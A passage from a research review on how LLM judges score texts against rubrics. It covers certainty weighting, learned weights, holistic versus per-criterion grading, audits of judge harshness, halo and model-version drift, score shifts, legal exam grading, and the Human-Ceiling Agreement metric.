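A scoring formula may improve more from new information than from recombining the same verdicts. In *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) give less weight to criteria on which the judge is unsure. They ask the judge about each criterion in six wordings, take the majority verdict, and treat that verdict as uncertain if the answers differ between wordings.

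To turn this into a weight, they use conformal calibration, which compares a new case with a set of cases whose correct answers are known. For each known case, they measure the distance between the share of "yes" answers and the correct answer, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. For a new case, they measure the distance from the majority verdict instead. The weight is:

weight = (1 + number of known cases with at least this distance) / (1 + number of known cases)

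Suppose the judge finds the museum reply hard to follow under four of the six wordings. The share of "easy to follow" answers is then 2/6, so the distance from the majority verdict of "no" is .33. If 299 of 1,999 known cases have a distance of at least .33, the weight is (299 + 1)/(1,999 + 1), or .15. A unanimous verdict has a distance of 0 and gets the full weight of 1.

If the judge is unanimous that the reply meets two other criteria, the score is 2 / (1 + 1 + 0.15), or 93 out of 100. With equal weights it would be 67. If the judge were also unanimous that the reply fails the third criterion, the score would be 67 under both methods. Uncertain failures therefore lower the score less than certain ones, and the same criterion can have different weights for two answers to the same question.

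Pan and colleagues tested the method on five sets of answer pairs with known human preferences. The table gives the accuracy of DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of their three judges. The middle column gives its accuracy when they took the majority of six verdicts without changing the weights, which separates the benefit of asking six times from the benefit of changing the weights.

| Benchmark | Equal weights, one verdict | Equal weights, majority of six | Certainty weights |
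|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 78.0% | 77.9% | 80.2% |
| ResearchQA | 63.3% | 64.5% | 69.8% |
| RM-Bench | 72.9% | 73.6% | 79.2% |
| RewardBench, hard chat questions | 76.6% | 78.1% | 81.0% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 62.5% | 68.2% | 75.9% |

Certainty weights raised the accuracy of the majority verdicts by 1.3 to 7.7 points across all three judges. Some of this gain may come from breaking ties. Two answers that meet the same number of criteria tie under equal weights, and the study counts a tie as half correct. If a fifth of the pairs were tied and certainty weights gave the correct verdict in 70% of them, accuracy would rise by 4 points.

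The method requires six requests per criterion and about 2,000 labelled judgements. Pan and colleagues took these judgements from a public data set for training judges and used the same calibration set for every benchmark. The method mathematically guarantees that correct verdicts will rarely get a low weight, provided the new cases resemble the labelled ones, but it doesn't guarantee that wrong verdicts will get a low weight. For example, if a judge calls the wrong ticket price minor in all six wordings, that label keeps its full influence.

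Certainty is also different from importance. A judge may find it easy to check whether a reply has the right format and hard to check whether its medical advice is safe. The certainty weights would then favour the format. Multiplying them by importance weights might solve this, but the study compares certainty weights only with equal weights and other measures of certainty.

Good criteria made a much bigger difference than either kind of weight. With equal weights, Qwen 3.8 Max reached 79.1% on RubricBench using criteria that people had checked, and 53.8% using criteria from a language model. Certainty weights raised the second figure to 55.1%.

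### Weights learned from earlier scores

A developer can estimate weights from answers that people have already graded instead of choosing them. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a paper on software for rubric-based grading, did this for 1,240 student answers to four university chemistry questions. Teaching assistants had marked which of 27 criteria the answers met and given each answer a total score, but the data did not include the points per criterion.

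A regression recovered those points almost exactly for three of the four questions. Each weight was within 0.07 of either one or two points, and together the weights explained at least 98.5% of the variation in the totals. Each of these questions had about 300 answers and six to eight criteria, or more than 40 answers per criterion. Dawes considered 15 to 20 necessary.

For the fourth question, the weights explained only 54% of the variation. Thirteen students received full marks with no criteria marked as met, because the assistants graded each of these answers as a whole. The assistants also adjusted the scores of 51 of the 298 answers by hand. Regression can recover a points scheme that people have followed, but not all human grading follows one.

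The same method could estimate tier weights from the number of minor and major errors in each text and the total score a person gave it. Kocmi and colleagues obtained their ratio of 4.8 to 1 in a similar way. The weights would depend on who marks the errors, so if a judge labels many major errors as minor, weights fitted to a person's labels will give totals that are too high.

In the chemistry data, judges that check criteria one at a time can also give too many marks. A full explanation of one point earned two marks and a partial explanation earned one. When Gemini 3 Flash checked the criterion for partial explanations, it agreed with the teaching assistants on only 5 of 32 answers (kappa = −.385). Rao and Callison-Burch found that the model tended to give credit for partial explanations where the assistants had not. One likely reason is that a full explanation also contains a partial one.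 An answer credited under both criteria would get three marks instead of two. A single criterion with three levels would prevent this.

In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) trained a model to combine the scores of ten judges, each scoring a different quality, such as truthfulness or clarity. They trained it on 80% of 2,000 answers and tested it on the rest. R² is the share of the variation in the target scores that a method explains.

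| Method | R² |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | .353 |
| Average of all ten | .498 |
| Average of all ten, shifted and stretched to fit | .544 |
| Best learned combination | .578 |

More than half of the improvement over the plain average came from adjusting its level and spread while still weighting all ten judges equally. Learning a weight for each judge and allowing curved relationships added only .034. A developer with few graded examples could therefore start by correcting the level and spread, which requires estimating only two numbers.

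Despite the paper's title, the target scores came from a language model, not from people. The model played 14 characters, among them a child, a professor and a chief executive, and a randomly chosen character scored each answer. When the target was the average of all 14 characters' scores, one of the learned combinations reached .695, probably because an average contains less random variation. These results provide little evidence of how much a learned formula would improve agreement with human graders.

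### Agreement on the heaviest criteria

Giving a criterion more weight helps only if the judge assesses that criterion reliably. In *MA-Bench*, the judge agreed with experts least on the criteria with the largest weights. Rao and Callison-Burch looked for a similar pattern in ResearcherBench, which tests AI research assistants on 65 questions about artificial intelligence. Experts wrote its 931 criteria and gave them weights from 1 for useful details to 3 for core findings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash graded reports from three AI research assistants.

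| Weight | Verdicts by each judge | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 74.2% | .477 |
| 2 | 1,422 | 80.9% | .566 |
| 3 | 381 | 80.8% | .532 |

In this table, agreement was lowest on the least important criteria. But this is agreement between two language models, while *MA-Bench* compares a model with people. Two judges can share a mistaken idea of what a core finding requires, so these figures don't show that judges are more accurate on important criteria.

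Disagreements about core findings still have a disproportionate effect, making up about 12% of all disagreements but 22% of the points in dispute. In three quarters of all disagreements, Gemini accepted a criterion that Claude rejected. Weighting can't cancel out a difference that usually runs in the same direction, and Gemini's average scores were 4 to 15 points higher than Claude's on a 100-point scale. Both judges ranked the three assistants in the same order, but the difference between the top two was statistically significant only in Claude's scores.

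### One overall score or several

Combining criteria is worthwhile only if it produces a better score than the judge would give directly, and for many tasks it may not. In a RAND report, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared five grading methods using five language models and four sets of expert-graded answers. The sets covered persuasive essays, specialist biology, practical biology tasks for AI agents, and attempts to get harmful answers from chatbots.

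Giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one score worked best. It reduced the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points of the scale compared with the researchers' baseline graders. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria consistently did worse than simpler methods. A checklist had no general advantage, though it may help small models and tasks with many separate requirements. Dev and colleagues recommend the whole rubric as the default, but advise developers to validate any grader against experts in the relevant field.

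This seems to contradict *DiscoX*, where separate requests beat one detailed prompt by 14 points. One explanation is that *DiscoX* measures how well the judge ranks translations, while the RAND study measures the distance between scores. A sum of separately graded criteria could do well on the first measure and badly on the second. The single prompt in *DiscoX* also has no separate step for removing duplicates, so the number of requests is not the only difference between the two setups.

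*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) also found closer agreement on overall scores. It tested five open models on almost 40,000 essays, with one prompt that only named the qualities to grade and the scale, and another that contained the full rubric. The table gives the quadratically weighted kappa with human scores for the best model, Llama 3.1 70B.

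| Essays | Human scores | Names and scale only | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | one overall score | .533 | .601 |
| DREsS | three criteria | .414 | .394 |
| ELLIPSE | six criteria | .321 | .235 |

The full rubric improved agreement on overall scores for all five models, but it lowered agreement on separate criteria in seven of ten comparisons. The rubric's length may be one reason for the drop. For ELLIPSE, it describes five levels of six criteria, so the prompt contains 30 paragraph-long descriptions.

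The study can't show that overall scoring is inherently easier, because the three sets contain different essays by different kinds of students and use different scales. Human scores for a narrow quality such as phrasing may be less reliable than overall scores, which would limit any judge's agreement with them. The essay results of Huynh and colleagues varied from one writing task to another and don't settle the question either.

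Kucia and colleagues also compared each criterion score with the matching human score and did not combine the criteria into a total. A weighted total might agree with people better than the separate scores do, since some of the errors in those scores would cancel out. To test this, the same people would have to give the same essays both an overall score and criterion scores. Researchers could then compare the judge's overall score with a weighted sum of its criterion scores. The order in which people give the two kinds of score might also affect the result, since people who have just filled in a points scheme may well choose an overall score close to its total.

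## Audits of judges as raters: harshness, halo and repeatability

Better weights don't help if the judge is stricter than other graders. Researchers in educational testing have long studied this tendency in human examiners. They also look for halo, where one overall impression spreads into the scores for separate criteria, and for drift, where a grader's standards change over time. In August 2026, Sunkavalli applied the field's methods to LLM judges. In this audit and the other studies in this section, graders awarded points, chose levels on a scale or gave yes-or-no verdicts, and none used deductions.

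### Similar correlations, different scores

Twelve judges each graded 977 practice essays three times. The essays were for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and the rubric has five criteria worth up to 200 points each. Sunkavalli preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses and tests before collecting the data.

The judges' scores correlated with the human scores at between .47 and .56, so the judges were nearly interchangeable by this measure. But the average score from Llama 3.3 70B was 30 points above the human average, and the average from Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 189 points below it, which gives the 219-point difference mentioned earlier. The human scores came from unidentified graders on websites that mark practice essays, so they are a weak standard for deciding which judge is right, but the difference between the two judges doesn't depend on the human scores.

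To compare LLM judges with trained graders, the audit used 1,400 English essays from four writing tasks, with two graders scoring each essay. On each task, the two graders' averages differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the averages of the harshest and most lenient of 11 judges differed by 15% to 33%. Even after allowing for the wider spread expected among 11 raters than between two, the judges' averages varied 8 to 15 times as much as the graders'.

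All 11 judges scored lower than the trained graders on all four tasks, but by very different amounts. Qwen3 32B scored 1% of the scale too low on one task and 32% too low on another. Llama 3.3, the only lenient judge on the Brazilian essays, scored 26.5% too low on one of the English tasks. Harshness also changed when the judges gave the Brazilian essays one score out of 1,000 instead of five criterion scores, by as much as 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores, or roughly 140 points. A developer who switches from overall scores to deductions should therefore measure the judge's harshness again.

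Sunkavalli also tested whether harshness distorts the choice of judge by estimating each judge's harshness on half of the Brazilian essays, removing it from the scores on the other half, and ranking the judges by quadratically weighted kappa before and after the correction. Sixteen pairs of judges changed places, but the largest reversal was .029, and chance could produce reversals of up to .107. The audit therefore found no evidence that correcting for harshness changes which judge agrees best with people, though it could have missed effects smaller than about .11.

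### When the model changes

The audit included five pairs of older and newer models from the same company. The table shows how the average ENEM score changed from the older model to the newer one in each pair.

| Older and newer model | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
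| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain. If a school moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years, its students' average would fall by 133 points, or 13% of the scale, even if they wrote equally well in both years. The direction is hard to predict, since one Sonnet update made the judge more lenient and the next made it harsher. All the models ran on one hosting platform, so changes to the platform's software may have contributed.

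Agreement with people also changed in four of the five pairs. Sunkavalli had predicted that only harshness would change, which would have made the problem easy to overlook. Having both versions grade the same essays is still a more direct check. With 20 essays, this would detect each of the four larger changes at least 86% of the time, but the 19-point change would need about 100. The old version must still be available for this check, and the provider blocked access to Sonnet 4 during the study.

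### Halo

Good writers tend to do well on every criterion, so high correlations between criterion scores don't prove that a judge has a halo problem. Sunkavalli used a statistical model to predict each score from the quality of the essay, the harshness of the judge and the difficulty of the criterion, then measured halo as the correlation that remained between the prediction errors for different criteria.

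In a test with six of the cheaper judges and 125 essays, asking for each criterion in a separate request lowered the median correlation from .31 to .16. The correlation fell for five of the six judges. This test was not part of the original plan.

Whether judges show more halo than people remains open. Judges seemed to show more in the planned comparison, but they graded the Brazilian essays while people graded the English ones. When both graded the same English essays, no judge showed more halo than the more affected of the two human graders. The measure is also unstable, because the same human graders had values between 0 and .26 when the statistical model included only people, and between .36 and .59 when it also included judges.

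Reducing halo may not make the total score more accurate. The audit did not test whether separate requests brought scores closer to human ones, and in the RAND study, splitting a rubric into separate criteria did worse than asking for one score. Halo matters more when someone uses the individual criterion scores, for example to decide whether a museum should fix its chatbot's facts or its grammar. In a deduction scheme, a judge that has just found a wrong price might also rate the grammar mistakes as more severe, but none of these studies tested that.

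### Why repeated runs don't make a score accurate

The ENEM data make it possible to calculate how much repetition helps. Sunkavalli separated the variation in the scores by source, and four of these sources concern the judges:

| Source | Variance, in squared points |
|---|---|
| Differences in average harshness | 4,048 |
| Harshness that depends on the essay task | 245 |
| Disagreements about particular essays | 3,471 |
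| Differences between runs of the same judge | 1,877 |

Averaging k runs divides only the last figure by k. The typical distance between one judge's score for an essay and the average judge's score for it is therefore:

typical distance = √(4,048 + 245 + 3,471 + 1,877/k)

This gives 98 points for a single run, 92 for the average of three and 89 for the average of ten. Averaging more runs can't bring the figure below 88. Removing the differences in average harshness would reduce the single-run figure from 98 to 75. Any harshness that all the judges share would be additional to these figures, because the formula measures distance from the average judge, not from a person.

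Most judges were consistent, with nine of the twelve reaching a reliability of .80 in a single run and the other three needing two. Much of the remaining variation came from running the judges at a temperature of 0.7 instead of 0. But on three of the four English tasks, even the best judge was further from the human scores than the two trained graders were from each other. On one of these tasks, its typical error was 3.54 points, compared with 1.88 between the two graders. GEMBA-MQM V2, which scores each segment ten times, has much the same limit, because repeated scoring can make a judge more consistent without bringing its scores closer to human ones.

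### Correcting harshness with a constant shift

The simplest correction uses a sample of texts graded by both people and the judge. The developer subtracts the judge's average score from the human average and adds the difference to each later judge score. Sunkavalli tested this on essays outside the sample. The table shows the root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large errors, averaged over the judges.

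| Correction | Essays graded by people | Error, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Constant shift | 10 | 167 |
| Constant shift | 30 | 162 |
| Constant shift | 100 | 160 |
| Shift and stretch | 100 | 154 |
| Matching the whole distribution of scores | 100 | 178 |

Ten essays bring most of the improvement, and Sunkavalli recommends 30 to 100. The most elaborate method did worse than a simple shift because it overfitted the small sample. In every case a large error remains, made up of the judges' disagreements with people about particular essays and any mistakes in the human scores.

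Shifting the scores makes a big difference when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After a shift based on 100 essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. Wrong decisions fell from 57% to 26%, which is still far too many to rely on the judge alone.

A constant shift also assumes that the judge is equally harsh towards good and bad texts. On the Brazilian essays, the judges' average was 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 points below it for the strongest. Some of this is a statistical artefact, because the top fifth includes essays whose grader was generous, and almost any second grader would score those lower. To avoid this, Sunkavalli grouped the English essays by one person's scores and compared the judges' scores with the other person's. The judges were still more lenient towards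 weak essays than strong ones on two of the four tasks. The third task showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse.

Deduction schemes have this problem too, since a judge's mistakes add up with each error in a text. Suppose a judge deducts 20% too much for every error. Texts that should lose 0, 20 and 50 points then lose 0, 24 and 60, an average of 4.7 points too many. Adding 4.7 points to every score would give the perfect text 104.7 and leave the worst one 5.3 points too low. Multiplying the deductions by 5/6 would correct all three scores.

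Using several judges doesn't correct for harshness if they are all too harsh. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three LLM judges with two decision models, which give a probability for each permitted answer but write no text. Seven of the nine sets of texts had human ratings on ordered levels. On six of these seven, all three LLM judges and Jev, one of the decision models, gave lower average ratings than people did.

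The gap was widest on a set of essays by language learners. The LLM judges matched the human level exactly in only 14% to 30% of cases, while a single human rater matched the average of the others in 51%. Perplexity's Decider, the other decision model, reached 47% or 51% depending on the question format, so the task is not impossible for a machine. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that human raters may follow conventions that the rubric doesn't mention. If such a convention makes every human rating one level higher, adding one level to the judge's ratings removes the difference.

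But a shift can't correct a mistaken yes-or-no verdict or a misjudgement of one particular answer. Different judges also often make the same mistakes. On the items where Jev was most confident but wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors were independent. Some of the overlap may come from the shared harshness, but a majority vote among these judges would still leave most of those errors in place.

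### Two legal exams

A shift also helps little when the judge barely distinguishes good texts from bad ones. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three language models take the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. The official committee and GPT-4o both graded the written judgments out of 100. The last column of the table subtracts 62.7 points, the average difference between the two graders.

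| Author of the text | Committee | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 25.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 27.3 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 22.3 |

The committee's scores spanned 29 points and GPT-4o's spanned 5. GPT-4o scored the committee's best and worst texts 3 points apart. After the shift, all three texts fall below the pass mark of 50, as they should. But Bielik, a small Polish model, still gets almost three times the committee's score, and the wrong text ranks first.

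The committee and GPT-4o differed most on the use of legal provisions, which was worth 30 points. The committee gave all three texts 0, partly because they misapplied provisions or cited ones that don't exist. GPT-4o gave all three 28, although it had a correct analysis of the case for comparison. Deductions would not have helped unless the judge had noticed the bad citations. The two graders almost agreed on language and style, worth 10 points, for the two stronger texts. The exam also disqualifies any text with a fundamental error, which is stricter than capping its score, and the committee found such errors in all three. The study covered only three texts and one older judge, so it can't show how common such failures are.

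The results for *BenGER*, the benchmark of German legal reasoning, were much better. Nagl and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini award points on ten criteria, worth between 2 and 20 points each. Three reviewers also graded each of 45 solutions without knowing who or what had written it. The reviewers' highest and lowest scores for a solution were 23.9 points apart on average. The judge's average error was 10.8 points on solutions by people, some of whom had used AI, and 13.1 on solutions by language models. This is roughly within the spread of the human graders, but the comparison somewhat favors the judge because the range of three scores is wider than one grader's distance from the average of the three.

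The judge passed the alternative annotator test, mentioned earlier, only on the human solutions. It failed on solutions by language models, where it did not win against any of the five reviewers. It did at least as well as a reviewer in about 41% of comparisons on those solutions, compared with 62% on the human ones. All six judges in the study did worse on the language models' solutions. There were only 15 of these solutions, which made the test harder to pass because a win has to be statistically significant. In the mathematics study by Mao and colleagues, by contrast, Gemini 3 Pro was closer to the experts on solutions by language models than on real students' work. A judge's agreement with experts on one kind of author is evidently a poor guide to its agreement on another.

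The six judges also differed in harshness. At a pass mark of 50, they passed 58–88% of the language models' solutions. After Nagl and colleagues corrected each judge's scores for their average difference from the reviewers' scores, the range narrowed to 46–62%. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from the second-highest pass rate to the lowest, so this constant correction may have been too large for its scores near the pass mark.

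The German judge may have done better than the Polish one for several reasons. It was a newer model. Its prompt described strong, middling and weak work for most criteria, and ruled out points for legal keywords that the writer didn't apply to the case. The German solutions also came from many different authors, which gave the judge a wider range of work to distinguish.

### Separating harshness from other effects

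The average difference between graders' scores can mislead if they graded different texts. Suppose human graders score mostly replies from chatbot A and an LLM judge scores mostly replies from chatbot B. If the judge's average is lower, the judge may be harsher or chatbot B may be worse. A statistical model can estimate both effects at once, as long as there is some overlap in what they scored.

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, present such a model for scores on an ordered scale. It assumes that each reply has a position φ on a hidden continuous scale and that cutpoints c divide this scale into the visible scores:

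log-odds of a score of j or lower = cⱼ − φ

φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × chatbot

Here "grader" is +1 for the judge and −1 for a person, so the difference in harshness is 2β₁. "Chatbot" is coded the same way. If 2β₁ is −1, the judge gives 5 or lower to 73% of the replies when a person does so for 50%, and 8 or lower to 96% when a person does so for 90%. The effect shrinks near the ends of the scale, so the model never predicts an impossible score, whereas a constant shift can.

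Further terms can test for other biases. A term for the combination of grader and chatbot shows whether the judge favours a particular model, such as its own. A term for length shows whether the judge rewards long answers, and a term for grader and item shows whether the two graders disagree about particular questions. The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each effect instead of a single estimate. The developer can decide in advance which differences are too small to matter. Dubois and colleagues mention a common limit of 0.18 on the hidden scale, which is enough to move a 50% share to 54.5%.

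All their examples use simulated data, so they show how the method works but provide no evidence about real judges. The same kind of model could be fitted to severity labels, because minor, major and critical are also ordered. This would separate a judge's general tendency to choose higher tiers from disagreements about particular errors. It would not detect errors the judge missed, because those have no label.

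### Items on which people disagree

Calibration and agreement studies usually combine several human scores into one, such as the median, and treat the result as correct. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* that this can make a judge look better than people. They reanalysed ratings of code summaries, code readability and commit messages (programmers' notes describing a change).

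Six people rated how well each of 400 commit messages explained the reason for a change. Their overall agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was .69, but it was only .40 on the half of the messages where ratings differed by two points or more. On these contested messages, GPT-4's agreement with the median human rating was .63. Comparing this with the .40 among individual people favours the judge, as comparisons with pooled scores usually do. When He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the other five, people reached .57, and GPT-4's lead was not statistically significant.

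Selecting items on which people disagree creates a second bias. If two staff members rate a reply 2 and 4, they disagree with each other, but a third rater who gives it a 3 matches their median exactly. He and colleagues demonstrated this with code summaries that each had three human ratings. They treated one rating as the judge's and selected summaries on which the other two differed. The human "judge" beat the human baseline by .48 on summaries of Java code and .39 on Python. GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries was smaller, at .26 and .30. Over all items, the best judge from each original study scored below the human baseline on every criterion, though not always significantly. Newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better.

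He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA) for cases that need a single figure. It compares the judge with individual human ratings and gives more weight to items on which people agree. For each item, H is the average distance between two people's ratings, J is the average distance between the judge and a person, and R is the average distance between a random scorer and a person. The random scorer uses each rating as often as people do overall but ignores the text.

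weight = R − H, or 0 if that is negative

HCA = sum of [weight × (R − J)] / sum of [weight × (R − H)]

A judge no better than the random scorer gets 0, and a judge as close to people as they are to one another gets 1. The paper works through an example with three items on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Human ratings | H | R | Weight | Judge's rating | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4 | 1.00 |
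| 4, 4, 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 0 | any | – |

HCA is (2.00 × 1.00 + 0.67 × 1.00) / (2.00 × 2.00 + 0.67 × 0.67), or .60. The third item doesn't count, because the human graders agree with one another less than they would with a random scorer. On the commit messages, the contested half received 17% of the weight. GPT-4 reached .87, while the newer Claude Opus 4.8 reached .76. Unlike a correlation, HCA falls if a judge is consistently too harsh, because it measures distances between scores.

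The drawback is that a judge can do badly on contested items with little effect on its HCA. He and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results for these items separately and leaving the items to human reviewers. In a deduction scheme, many contested items would be errors on the border between minor and major. HCA would give them little weight, even though confusing these two tiers can change a score considerably.
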